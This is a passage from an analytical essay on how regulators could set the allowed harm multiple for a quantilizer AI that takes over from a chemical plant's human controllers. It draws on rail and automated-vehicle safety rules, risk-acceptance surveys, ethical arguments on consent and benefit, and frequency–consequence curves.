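France applies a stricter rule, known as GAME (from the French for "globally at least equivalent"), to new rail technology. According to *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a new or altered system must have a "global level of safety" at least equal to that of the existing system, or of existing systems that do a comparable job. Under this rule, M is 1 if the quantilizer takes over from the plant's human controllers.

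European Union rules allow something similar. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, lists three ways for a railway company to show that the risk from a change is acceptable. It can follow an established code of practice, compare the change with a similar existing system, or estimate the risk explicitly. Van Veen notes that the method assumes the present situation is safe. This is reasonable for European railways, but for an activity as dangerous as farming, a rule of "no worse than now" would preserve a much more doubtful standard.

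The word "global" in the French rule means that a system may be worse in one respect if it is better in another. At the chemical plant, the accidents that kill 1, 10 or 50 people account for 0.0022 of the 0.0042 expected deaths a year. A system that prevented all of these could make the accident that kills 1,000 about 2.1 times as frequent without increasing the expected deaths. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one large accident is worse than many small ones, which the rule does not specify.

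Spouge and Skjong point out that much also depends on which system is used for comparison. If another plant of the same type were five times as dangerous, a company could compare its quantilizer with that plant and justify M = 5 relative to its own controllers. The baseline can also shift through training data. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 runs the plant for some years, and engineers then use its decisions as the base distribution for a second quantilizer, also with q = 0.1. Each system can be up to ten times as harmful as its base distribution, so the second could be up to 100 times as harmful as the humans.

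Criteria also differ in whether they allow total harm to grow with activity. The European Union's railway safety directive tracks accident rates, so deaths may rise as traffic grows. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, aims to prevent any increase in the number of serious incidents that air traffic management causes, even if the number of flights grows. Spouge and Skjong call this very demanding for a growing industry, especially because collisions tend to increase with the square of the traffic.

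If activity grows by a factor g and the total harm must not increase, M can be at most 1/g. For example, if a quantilizer made it profitable to run ten similar plants instead of one, M could be at most 0.1. If harm grows with the square of activity, as with collisions, the limit would be 1/g², or 0.01 in this example. If the criterion limited the rate of harm per unit of activity instead of the total, M could stay at 1. A rate is the better measure when the extra activity also benefits the people who bear the risk, but a total better protects anyone who lives near all ten plants.

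### A guarantee and a record

On one reading of "no worse than the humans", a regulator might require the theorem to guarantee that a quantilizer's expected harm won't exceed the human level. Only pure imitation (q = 1) meets that requirement. Even q = 0.99 fails, because the theorem then allows expected harm of up to about 1.01 times the human level. Read this way, the French rule forbids every quantilizer that improves on human scores.

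Alternatively, the regulator might require only that the system's actual harm be no greater than the human's. With q = 0.1, the system passes if the best-scoring tenth of human policies causes no more than a tenth of the total harm. Even a system with a very small q could in principle pass, provided that high-scoring policies are no more dangerous than the rest.

The two readings suit different accidents. Small leaks happen often enough for a company to compare the system's record with that of the humans. Under human control, a fatal accident happens at the plant about once in 1,000 years, so ten years without one is almost no evidence about the system's fatal accident rate. The ceiling is still useful for these accidents. A regulator could require measured harm to be no worse than under the humans and also cap M at 5, as the mortality criterion would at a new plant. The cap would limit the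 damage if the measurements were misleading.

### Automated cars and the people they replace

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a machine taking over a dangerous task from people, and governments have included a comparison with human drivers in their standards. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. This requires an actual multiple below 1, so it is slightly stricter than the French rail rule. The commission accepted technically unavoidable accidents as long as the overall balance is positive.

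Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without such vehicles. The second test includes the effect on everyone, including any effect of extra traffic. The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

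Members of the public tend to want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people. Some judged whether various frequencies of traffic deaths would be acceptable for self-driving cars, and others did the same for human-driven cars. The study then compared the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe, a multiple of 0.2 to 0.25. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's, a multiple of 0.01.

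*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) investigated the reasons in three experiments with 4,566 participants. It found that people distrust algorithms and also believe that they themselves drive better than average. To someone who believes this, a car exactly as safe as the average driver seems less safe than their own driving.

These answers are weak evidence for setting a limit, because the respondents did not have to give anything up. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year and that a system that would kill 500 is ready to replace them all. Each year spent waiting for one that would kill 250 would mean 500 more deaths. Many people are also wrong to believe that they drive better than average. But some are right, and a driver with half the average risk would face twice that risk in a car with an average record.

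Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, examined 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared the crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, so the measured multiples are about 0.15 and 0.08. The first would satisfy even the tolerable level in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

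The figure for serious injuries comes from only a handful of crashes, though, and the study has even less data on deaths. US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused less than one death over the distance in the study. The data support a multiple well below 1 for injuries, but the multiple for deaths remains uncertain.

### Which human to compare with

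The standard so far has been the average human, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or inexperienced. Suppose careless controllers run the chemical plant one year in ten and expose the resident to a risk of 11 in a million in those years. Careful controllers run it the rest of the time, with a risk of 1 in a million. The average is still 2 in a million. A system only as safe as the careful controllers would have an actual multiple of 0.5 relative to the average, so the British standard for drivers would be twice as strict here as the French rail rule.

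The result can depend heavily on which human the system is compared with. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, simulated real fatal crashes with different drivers. A hypothetical human who was never impaired and always watched the road would have avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions, and Waymo's system would have avoided 75 per cent. The system's multiple is therefore 0.25 compared with the people who actually crashed and 0.67 compared with the ideal human.

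The vehicle matters as well as the driver, since newer cars have better brakes and automatic safety features. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models, so the stricter comparison made little difference in this case.

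Operating conditions can matter more, so a fair comparison has to match those in which the system will work. Data from a major European railway operator suggest that train drivers avoid about 28 per cent of collisions with obstacles in good visibility, but only about 12 per cent across all conditions, because at night and on curves they often see the obstacle too late. An automated train that avoided 20 per cent in every condition would beat the overall human figure but do worse than a driver in good visibility.

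The choice of humans affects a quantilizer's design as well as the test, because its base distribution need not include everyone. If engineers build that distribution only from the careful controllers' choices, the resident's risk is at most 1 in a million divided by q. With q = 0.5 this is 2 in a million, so the system can improve on human scores and still be guaranteed to pose no more risk than the average human. In general, if the chosen people cause 1/k of the average harm, q can be as low as 1/k without losing this guarantee. With experts ten times as safe as the average, the system could draw from the top tenth of their choices.

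This is probably the best way to reconcile a useful quantilizer with a strict replacement rule, but it requires knowing which controllers are careful. Fatal accidents are too rare to identify them, so engineers would have to rely on minor incidents or on training and qualifications. Raw accident rates can also mislead, because experts often get the hardest jobs. If the regulator insists on a guarantee that the system will be as safe as the careful controllers, q has to be 1 again.

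The human standard may also become harder to measure. If most cars drive themselves, the remaining human drivers will be an unusual group, perhaps enthusiasts or people who can't afford a new car. A regulator could keep using the accident rate from an earlier year, but that would hold machines to an old standard long after safer machines were available. The French rule avoids this by comparing each new system with the existing one, whether or not a human runs it. Once a machine with a better record has replaced the humans, its successor has to be at least as safe as that machine.

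## Whether benefit and consent justify a higher multiple

The French rail rule keeps M at 1, yet people often accept more danger when they choose it or benefit from it. On HSE's figures, five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries an annual chance of death of about 1 in 100, which is 100 times Britain's limit for a member of the public. If choice and benefit can justify that risk, they might also justify running the chemical plant with M well above 1.

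### What accident records reveal

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, who later proposed the bound of 1 in 10,000 for reactors, tried to measure how much choice and benefit affect the risk people accept. He claimed that society had arrived, by trial, error and correction, at acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. Accident statistics would therefore show which risks people accept and, if those preferences last, what they will accept from the next technology.

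In the American data, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from imposed ones with the same benefit. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit. If people already accept the plant's risk under human control, and a quantilizer multiplies the benefit by b, the cube law allows M = b³. Doubling the benefit would justify M = 8, and M = 50 would require about 3.7 times the benefit.

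Starr derived the cube law from two sets of data. One compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and the other compared the estimated risks and benefits of several common activities. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) repeated the analysis with the same figures and got different results. Starr had counted a miner's whole wage as payment for danger, although people in safe jobs also get paid. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, the accepted risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. For voluntary activities in general, it rose with the benefit to the power 1.8.

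The curve for imposed risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electricity and natural hazards, and most people would call driving and flying voluntary. Natural hazards have no benefit, so their position on the graph was arbitrary. Without them, the other three points showed risk rising with roughly the sixth power of benefit. Depending on the fit, doubling the benefit could justify M = 2, 3.5, 8 or 64. The fitted curves for voluntary and imposed risks also cross, so the data don't support a fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

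Estimates of benefit are just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, based on the income the country might lose without it. Otway and Cohen used the utility industry's sales instead and got at most $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit, that tenfold difference changes the accepted risk 1,000-fold, as much as the supposed gap between voluntary and imposed risks. Otway and Cohen add that later writers often dropped the proper caveats Starr had attached to his results.

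Better data would not remove the problem with the first premise, because people decide based on what they believe about a danger, and the records show only how many died. Someone who stays beside a chemical plant may not know the risk, or may not be able to afford to move.

### Asking people what they accept

Doubts like these led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues to ask people directly. The 76 participants in their 1978 survey were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon and members' husbands. They rated either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, then judged whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, by what factor it should change. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online with 75 Americans in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

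| Judgement of the present risk | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |

The 1978 answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already found an acceptable balance. The 2013 answers fit it better, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer or the later sample was more varied.

The factors people gave are harm multiples relative to the present risk. In 2013 the average answers were that cars should be 4.7 to 7.9 times safer, an M of about 0.13 to 0.21. For nuclear power M was about 0.4. People would accept slightly more risk from commercial aviation, with M at most about 1.4, and none of the 30 activities had a clearly higher figure. But the numbers are rough. The same people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were content with the present risk from handguns, which they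 rated the most dangerous item on the list.

Evidence that benefit raises the accepted risk is also weak. In 1978 the correlation between benefit and accepted risk was 0.42 among people who rated risks first and 0.31 among those who rated benefits first, so benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant correlation in either group.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, report that the risks people accept in these surveys depend on familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, as well as choice. Two broad factors, how much people dread a hazard and how poorly they understand it, summarise most of these characteristics. People also tend to rate voluntary risks as controllable and well known, so some of the apparent effect of consent in the accident records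 may come from control or knowledge.

Nuclear power was rated badly on almost every characteristic in *Rating the Risks*, an earlier study by the same researchers. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, but Active Club members ranked it eighth. A regulator who set M by opinion poll would therefore get a different value depending on which group was polled. A newly installed AI system would probably be rated badly too, because it is unfamiliar and the neighbours can't control it. Unfamiliarity is a good reason for a lower multiple if it means the risk estimate may be wrong, but a weaker reason if people merely need time to get used to the system, since getting used to it would not make them safer.

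### When one person takes the risk and another benefits

Even a reliable average of what people accept would not show that the people in danger are the ones who benefit. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose benefits to the country outweigh the harm to its neighbours' health, a case much like HSE's dam. An analyst who adds up the benefits and harms approves the factory without ever having to justify it to the neighbours.

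In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman would have a 90 per cent chance of dying if sent in. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 10, but Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. This is less convincing than the Swedish factory example, since sparing one man would kill about ten others on average. Most of the objection would disappear if he volunteered.

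Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, points out an odd contrast between risk analysis and mainstream economics. Economists avoid saying that one person's gain outweighs another's loss, so they do not endorse taking money from the rich without their consent to give to the poor. Risk analysts, however, accept rich people exposing a poor person to danger if the rich gain enough from it.

*A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) attributes the method's ethical faults to people who use it in biased ways. That is a fair reply to critics of slanted studies, but it does not answer Hansson's objection. Even an unbiased analyst who added up everyone's gains and losses would approve the Swedish factory.

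The opposite rule, that nobody may be exposed to a risk without gaining more from it personally, is too strict. Like a right against every slight risk, it would forbid driving and, as Hansson says, almost all technology. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same result because it gives each person a veto. Near the plant, M could be no higher than the most cautious resident would accept. If each of 1,000 residents independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to some multiple, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 23,000.

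Hansson therefore looks at whole systems of risk. We endanger each other by driving, but we are both better off if we are both allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone near another factory bears the risk of making what you buy. Yet a system can benefit everyone and still be unfair, for example if a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule permits a risk only if it belongs to an equitable system that works to the exposed person's advantage.

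Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open what counts as equitable. Some people also impose little risk on others in exchange for the risk they bear. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, argues that it can be too strict to condemn risks that people impose on each other when the benefits are widely shared, but concedes that a pedestrian who never drives has a stronger complaint. People living near a chemical plant are in a similar position, since they pose no comparable danger to its owners.

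### Why workers may face more risk than neighbours

British practice already gives some weight to benefit and consent, because its risk limit for workers is ten times as high as its limit for the public. HSE observes that people accept risks at work for a personal benefit, such as pay, but demand that risks others impose on them be much lower. Workers can also resign, and they usually know more about the danger and have more control over it than the public does. If a worker at the plant had the same baseline risk as the most exposed resident, the limits would allow up to M = 500 for the worker but only M = 50 for the resident.

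Pay is a weaker justification for higher risk than it seems. Otway and Cohen found that danger accounted for at most a tenth of industrial wages. In American coal mining, the smaller mines had more accidents but generally paid less. Consent also means less when a town has only one large employer. *Ethical problems in radiation protection* urges more caution about letting workers receive higher doses than the public.

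Workers who took their jobs when humans ran the plant agreed to the risk from human operators, but not to ten times that risk from a quantilizer. Consent can justify the higher multiple only if the company asks them again and they can refuse without losing their livelihoods.

### Three cases for a harm multiple

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. These combinations also matter for M. The table covers hypothetical cases in which each exposed person has the same baseline risk as the plant's most exposed resident, 2 in a million a year, and the quantilizer doubles the total benefit.

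| Who is at risk | Starr's patterns | British limits | Hansson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user, who has agreed | Up to 1,000 times the multiple for an imposed risk | 500, if the user counts as a worker | Whatever an informed user chooses |
| Bystanders who share the benefit | 8 | 50 | Depends on each bystander's gain and on fair shares |
| Bystanders who gain nothing | 8 | 50 | 1 at most, unless the wider system repays them |

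The surveys suggest that people would accept the most risk from a familiar system that its user controls, and the least from an unfamiliar one that unfairly endangers outsiders, but they give no separate figures for these cases.

When only the user is at risk, all three roles belong to one person, and there is a good case for letting that person choose a high multiple. The user should agree to the ceiling, not to an optimistic estimate of the risk. But a factor of 1,000 is too high to be a credible limit. Applied to the British public limit, it would allow a 1 in 10 chance of death every year, ten times the risk of the weekend climber. Society also regulates voluntary risks when they affect enough people, as HSE notes of road safety. The plant would fit this case only if its owner worked there alone and had no neighbours within range. Consent could therefore justify more frequent accidents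 that kill one person, but rarely those that kill 50 or 1,000.

If bystanders share the benefit, their gain can be compared with their own added risk. With M = 50, the resident's yearly risk could rise by 98 in a million. At $6 million a death, the figure in Adler's example of the polluting process, that added risk is valued at $588 a year, compared with $108 for M = 10. Lower rents or cheaper heating worth more than this would leave the resident better off on average. If 1,000 residents faced the risk at M = 50 and the quantilizer raised profits by $10 million a year, the company could compensate them all with less than 6 per cent of the extra profit. The residents would benefit, but they could reasonably ask whether their share was fair. They have also not individually agreed to the arrangement, and HSE leaves such choices to public discussion and representative institutions.

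The views disagree most about bystanders who gain nothing. Because Starr measured benefit as an average over society, doubling it justifies M = 8 under his cube law, even if the neighbours get none of it. If benefit were measured for the neighbours alone, it would be zero, and the cube law would allow no risk. The British limits also permit M = 50 here, subject to the duty to reduce risk, because the benefit that makes a risk tolerable may go to other people. Hansson's rule requires a justification even for the human-run plant, and a further one for a higher multiple.

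Only the extra benefit that the neighbours get from higher multiples can make up for the extra risk to them. The company could reply that the neighbours also benefit from other dangerous industries elsewhere. Those benefits may justify the plant under human control, but the neighbours would have most of them even if humans ran every plant.

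## Frequency–consequence curves and the limit on large accidents

A company could compensate each neighbour of the chemical plant for an added yearly risk of death, but the payment would be the same whether accidents would kill the neighbours one at a time or all together. Safety engineers show this difference on an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

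To draw a frequency–consequence curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents with their frequencies, sorts them by number of deaths and adds up the frequencies, starting from the worst. For the plant under human control, the curve rises from F(1,000) = 2 × 10⁻⁶ to F(1) = 10⁻³. It is flat between the four accident sizes. For example, no accident kills between 51 and 999 people, so F(51) equals F(1,000).

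The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths a year, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, points out. An accident that kills 50 people counts once in F(1), once in F(2) and so on up to F(50), so it contributes 50 times its frequency. For the plant, the sum is:

(1 × 10⁻³) + (9 × 10⁻⁴) + (40 × 10⁻⁵) + (950 × 2 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.0042

Engineers usually draw both axes on logarithmic scales to fit the whole range, which makes the area hard to judge by eye. The flat stretch from 51 to 1,000 deaths lies at the bottom of the plot, yet it contributes almost half the total.

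Limits on individual risk can fail to account for large accidents at all. HSE gives the example of a supermarket in an area where someone living in a house would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper faces a tiny risk because they are there only briefly, but a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people. HSE therefore treats a shop with 300 people at peak times like a development of 30 houses when it advises on planning applications.

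### From Farmer's diagram to Canvey Island

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, drew an early and influential curve of this kind in 1967. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), regulators at the time judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a chosen list of accidents, and Farmer thought the choice arbitrary. He proposed considering the whole range of accidents instead, and allowing larger releases of radioactive iodine only at lower frequencies. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) reproduces his diagrams, which have release size on one axis and years between releases on the other. In the first diagram, a release ten times as large had to be ten times as rare, but the line Farmer proposed was steeper.

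Each point on Farmer's diagram represented one release and its frequency. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) distinguish limits on separate accident sequences from limits on cumulative curves. If a limit applied to each sequence separately, a designer could divide one sequence into ten more specific ones, each a tenth as frequent, and all ten might pass where the original had failed. A limit on an FN curve prevents this because the curve adds their frequencies together.

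The British limit comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE studied the danger that industrial installations posed to nearby residents. The IAEA Bulletin's *Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie* puts the individual risk from the existing installations at 530 in a million a year before the resulting safety improvements and 130 in a million after them. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, although it was above the limit of 100 in a million that HSE later adopted for the public.

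On this basis, HSE's 2001 guide proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works next to a housing estate, particularly where there is some choice about accepting the danger.

Other official documents drew different figures from Canvey. In its 1992 publication on nuclear power, HSE put the chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. An advisory committee on the transport of dangerous substances used the same frequency for 500 deaths. Casualties may include the injured, so the figure of 1,500 is not directly comparable, but the committee's limit is ten times looser than the one in the 2001 guide. The 2001 limit may be stricter because, as HSE wrote in 1992, society might reasonably demand a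 lower risk where it has some choice.

There is little evidence for any of these numbers. They rest mainly on one political decision about installations that already existed, and they reflect what ministers would tolerate rather than what the residents would have agreed to. Engineers who designed a petrochemical store on Tokyo Bay used a similar argument. According to TU Delft, they persuaded the regulator by plotting the store's risk beside that of engineering works around the world. They assumed that society accepted the risk from works it had already built. This assumption is no stronger here than when Starr applied it to accident statistics.

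HSE says that FN curves have drawbacks but have proved helpful "in the absence of much else" if people use them sensibly. It adds that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as floods from a burst dam or crushing in a sports stadium. An AI system that runs a chemical plant falls within the intended use. A regulator would need to justify the limit separately for a system that controls traffic or gives medical advice.

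### The smallest ratio sets the multiple

HSE's criterion fixes only one point, so a regulator needs a rule for accidents of other sizes. The simplest is a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes:

C(N) = 0.01/N

This line passes through 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, and an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Some countries use steeper lines, which are stricter on large accidents.

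A system is tolerable if its FN curve is nowhere above the line. Since a quantilizer can make any class of accident at most M times as frequent, its curve is at most M × F(N) at every N, where F(N) is the human curve. To guarantee that the system stays on or below the line, we need M × F(N) ≤ C(N) for every N. The largest permissible multiple is therefore:

M = the smallest value of C(N)/F(N)

Only the four accident sizes at the plant need checking. Each flat stretch of the curve ends at one of these sizes, and the line falls throughout the stretch, so the ratio of the line to the curve is smallest at that end.

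| Deaths (N) | Frequency under humans, F(N) | Limit, C(N) | C(N)/F(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

M can be at most 5, so the quantilizer could draw from the top fifth of human choices. HSE's own point, at 50 deaths, would allow an M of 20. The limit of 5 comes from extending the line to an accident that humans would cause once in 500,000 years, and nobody can check that frequency against experience. If the true frequency were five times the estimate, M would have to be 1.

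The transport committee's reading of Canvey raises the whole line tenfold, to 0.1/N, and the plant's multiple to 50. If the committee's assumption is right, Canvey itself would fail the stricter line of 0.01/N, even though that line is based on Canvey's risk, which ministers judged just tolerable. The committee assumed that an accident there could kill 500 people with a frequency of 1 in 5,000, which is ten times what the stricter line allows.

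For the supermarket, the line is much stricter than the individual limit. Suppose the shop always has 300 people in it, each shopper spends an hour a week there, and an accident that would kill everyone inside has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. A shopper's risk is then about 6 in 100 million a year, and the British public limit would allow an M of almost 1,700. The line allows a frequency of 1 in 30,000 a year for 300 deaths, so M can be only 3.3.

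For an isolated house, the individual limit is instead the stricter one. If one resident faces a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year and nobody else is in danger, the individual limit allows M = 2 and the frequency–consequence line allows M = 200. A regulator therefore needs both limits, and the smaller multiple applies.

### Curves that fall more slowly than the line

A real FN curve has many more accident sizes than the plant's. Suppose that it roughly follows a power law, F(N) = A/Nᵃ, where A is the frequency of accidents with at least one death. The larger the exponent a, the faster the frequency falls as accidents get bigger. Dividing the line by this curve gives:

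C(N)/F(N) = (0.01/A) × Nᵃ⁻¹

If a is greater than 1, the ratio rises with N, so accidents with one death set the multiple. If a equals 1, the curve is parallel to the line and the ratio is the same for every N. If a is less than 1, the ratio falls as N rises, so the largest possible accident sets the multiple. If accident size has no upper limit in this last case, the ratio approaches zero, so no multiple above zero is small enough to meet the criterion and even the humans fail it.

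With A = 1 in 1,000, as at the plant, the largest permissible multiples are:

| Exponent a | Largest accident kills 1,000 | Largest accident kills 100,000 | Largest accident kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

The last column uses the world's population, although it is doubtful whether a line derived from Canvey Island means anything at that scale.

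Exponents below 1 are realistic over at least part of the range. HSE estimated that a nuclear accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as one killing 100, while much larger accidents were substantially less likely. The exponent is therefore close to zero between 100 and 1,000 deaths, and the permissible multiple falls almost tenfold. At the chemical plant, the frequency falls only fivefold between 50 and 1,000 deaths, which gives an exponent of about 0.54.

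The answer then depends on where the curve stops. At a chemical plant the cut-off has a physical basis, since an explosion or a cloud of gas can kill only the people within range, but a small change in the assumptions can still matter a great deal. Suppose that in half of the accidents the analyst expects to kill 1,000 people, the wind would carry the gas into a town and kill 10,000. F(1,000) stays the same, but F(10,000) is now 1 in a million per year, which is exactly the limit. M drops from 5 to 1, and the company can no longer use a quantilizer that improves on human scores.

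A regulator could instead cut off the criterion line, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains can be done at a frequency or at a number of deaths. If the regulator ignored accidents rarer than 1 in a million a year, the line would stop falling at 10,000 deaths. For the curve with a = 0.5, M would then be 0.1 however large the worst accident was. But the regulator would be treating an accident that killed 10,000 people like one that killed 10 million, as long as both were rare enough, and Adler's objection to negligible risks would apply with much more force. A cut-off in deaths could make accidents above a certain size intolerable at any frequency. If humans had any chance of causing one, no multiple would then be low enough.

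### Two tolerable systems that score 0.55 together

Evans and Verlander (1997) reject criterion lines altogether, arguing in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines are inconsistent and lead to unreasonable conclusions. They measure intolerability by v, the largest value of F(N)/C(N). A system is just tolerable at v = 1 and intolerable above it. F(N)/C(N) is the reciprocal of the ratio used for the plant, so the largest permissible multiple, M, is 1/v. For the plant, v = 0.2 and M = 5. Any fault in v is therefore also a fault in M.

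Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, explain that judging a system by v is a minimax rule, which depends only on the worst point on the curve. At the plant, preventing every accident that kills 1, 10 or 50 people would halve the expected deaths but leave v at 0.2 and M at 5.

The differences can be larger. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares systems that only just meet the line 0.01/N. A system with a single accident size causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that size is. Another system touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000, so its expected deaths are:

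0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

The line treats the two as equally tolerable, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

Evans and Verlander consider inconsistency the more serious fault. They require that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable too, when the limit for the pair is the sum of the separate limits. Evans and Høj show that FN lines can break this rule, using the line C(N) = 1/N, which is 100 times looser than the British one. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Another has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Each has v = 1:

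0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1

The limit for the pair is 1/N + 1/N = 2/N. Accidents killing 10 or more have a combined frequency of 0.11, against a limit of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.55. Accidents killing 100 or more have a frequency of 0.01, against a limit of 0.02, which gives 0.5. The pair therefore has v = 0.55 instead of 1.

Neither system has changed, and together they still kill two people a year on average. However, M could be at most 1 for a quantilizer that replaced the humans in either system alone, but up to 1.8 for one that replaced them in both.

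This kind of pooling can only loosen the limit. At any N, the ratio for the pair lies between the ratios for the two systems, so the pair's v is never higher than the larger of their separate v values. Systems that pass separately therefore always pass together, but a pair may pass even if both systems fail separately. If both accidents in the example were 1.5 times as frequent, each system would have v = 1.5 and the pair would have v = 0.825. A company with two intolerable plants could make them pass by asking the regulator to assess them jointly.

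Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, or average harm, instead. To calculate it, an analyst gives an accident with n deaths a disutility u(n), multiplies by its frequency f(n) and adds up all the accidents:

U = Σ f(n)u(n)

If u(n) = n, this is the expected number of deaths. Such totals add up across systems, so two systems that are each exactly at their limit are also exactly at their joint limit, which removes the inconsistency. The measure also suits a quantilizer, whose guarantee bounds expected harm. If the limit is B and the value under human control is U, M can be at most B/U.

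B is hard to choose. A system with accidents of only one size, at the frequency the British line allows, has 0.01 expected deaths a year. If the regulator used that figure for B, M for the plant would be 0.01/0.0042, or 2.4. Høj's system, which touches the line everywhere, has 0.075 expected deaths a year, and using that figure would make M 18. The FN line gives an M of 5, between the two. Using expected deaths doesn't solve the problem of large accidents either, because with an exponent of 1 or less, total expected deaths keep growing as the largest accident grows.

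British regulators knew of the criticism but kept using FN curves. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use*, compares measures that HSE considered for planning decisions near hazardous sites. FN curves are widely accepted, work for many types of risk and have better-established criteria than the other measures. Expected deaths are easier to understand but less informative. O'Donnell mentions the objection that FN curves are not a disutility function, cites a 1998 note by I. L. Hirst that considered it, and concludes that the curves have no significant disadvantages.

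These are good reasons to draw the curve, but weaker reasons to let one point on it decide the outcome. O'Donnell describes a more flexible approach, in which the curve's position relative to several guideline lines gives a first impression and its shape shows whether frequent small accidents or rare large ones cause most of the expected deaths. For the plant, a regulator could see that the accident killing 1,000 limits M to 5, then ask whether a cheaper precaution, such as storing less of the chemical, would remove it. Expected deaths alone would not reveal this. A cap on expected deaths alongside the line would address the line's main weakness, and the stricter figure of 0.01 would reduce M to 2.4.

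### What counts as one system

Two systems assessed together can get a different verdict than each would get alone, so the result depends on what the regulator counts as a single system. HSE applies its limit to any industrial activity whose risk it assesses as a whole, such as all the chemical units one company controls on a site, a pipeline across the country, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

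Britain had about 1,400 sites under its major accident regulations in 2009, and O'Donnell reports that about 50 of them exceeded the criterion for 50 casualties. If all 1,400 were exactly at the limit, the country could expect an accident killing 50 or more people every three or four years. The public might well find that total risk intolerable, even though each site would be just tolerable on its own.

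Suppose that one AI system took over 1,400 sites identical to the plant. The table applies the same line, 0.01/N, to different units.

| The line applies to | Largest M |
|---|---|
| Each site | 5 |
| Each company, with ten sites | 0.5 |
| All 1,400 sites together | 0.004 |

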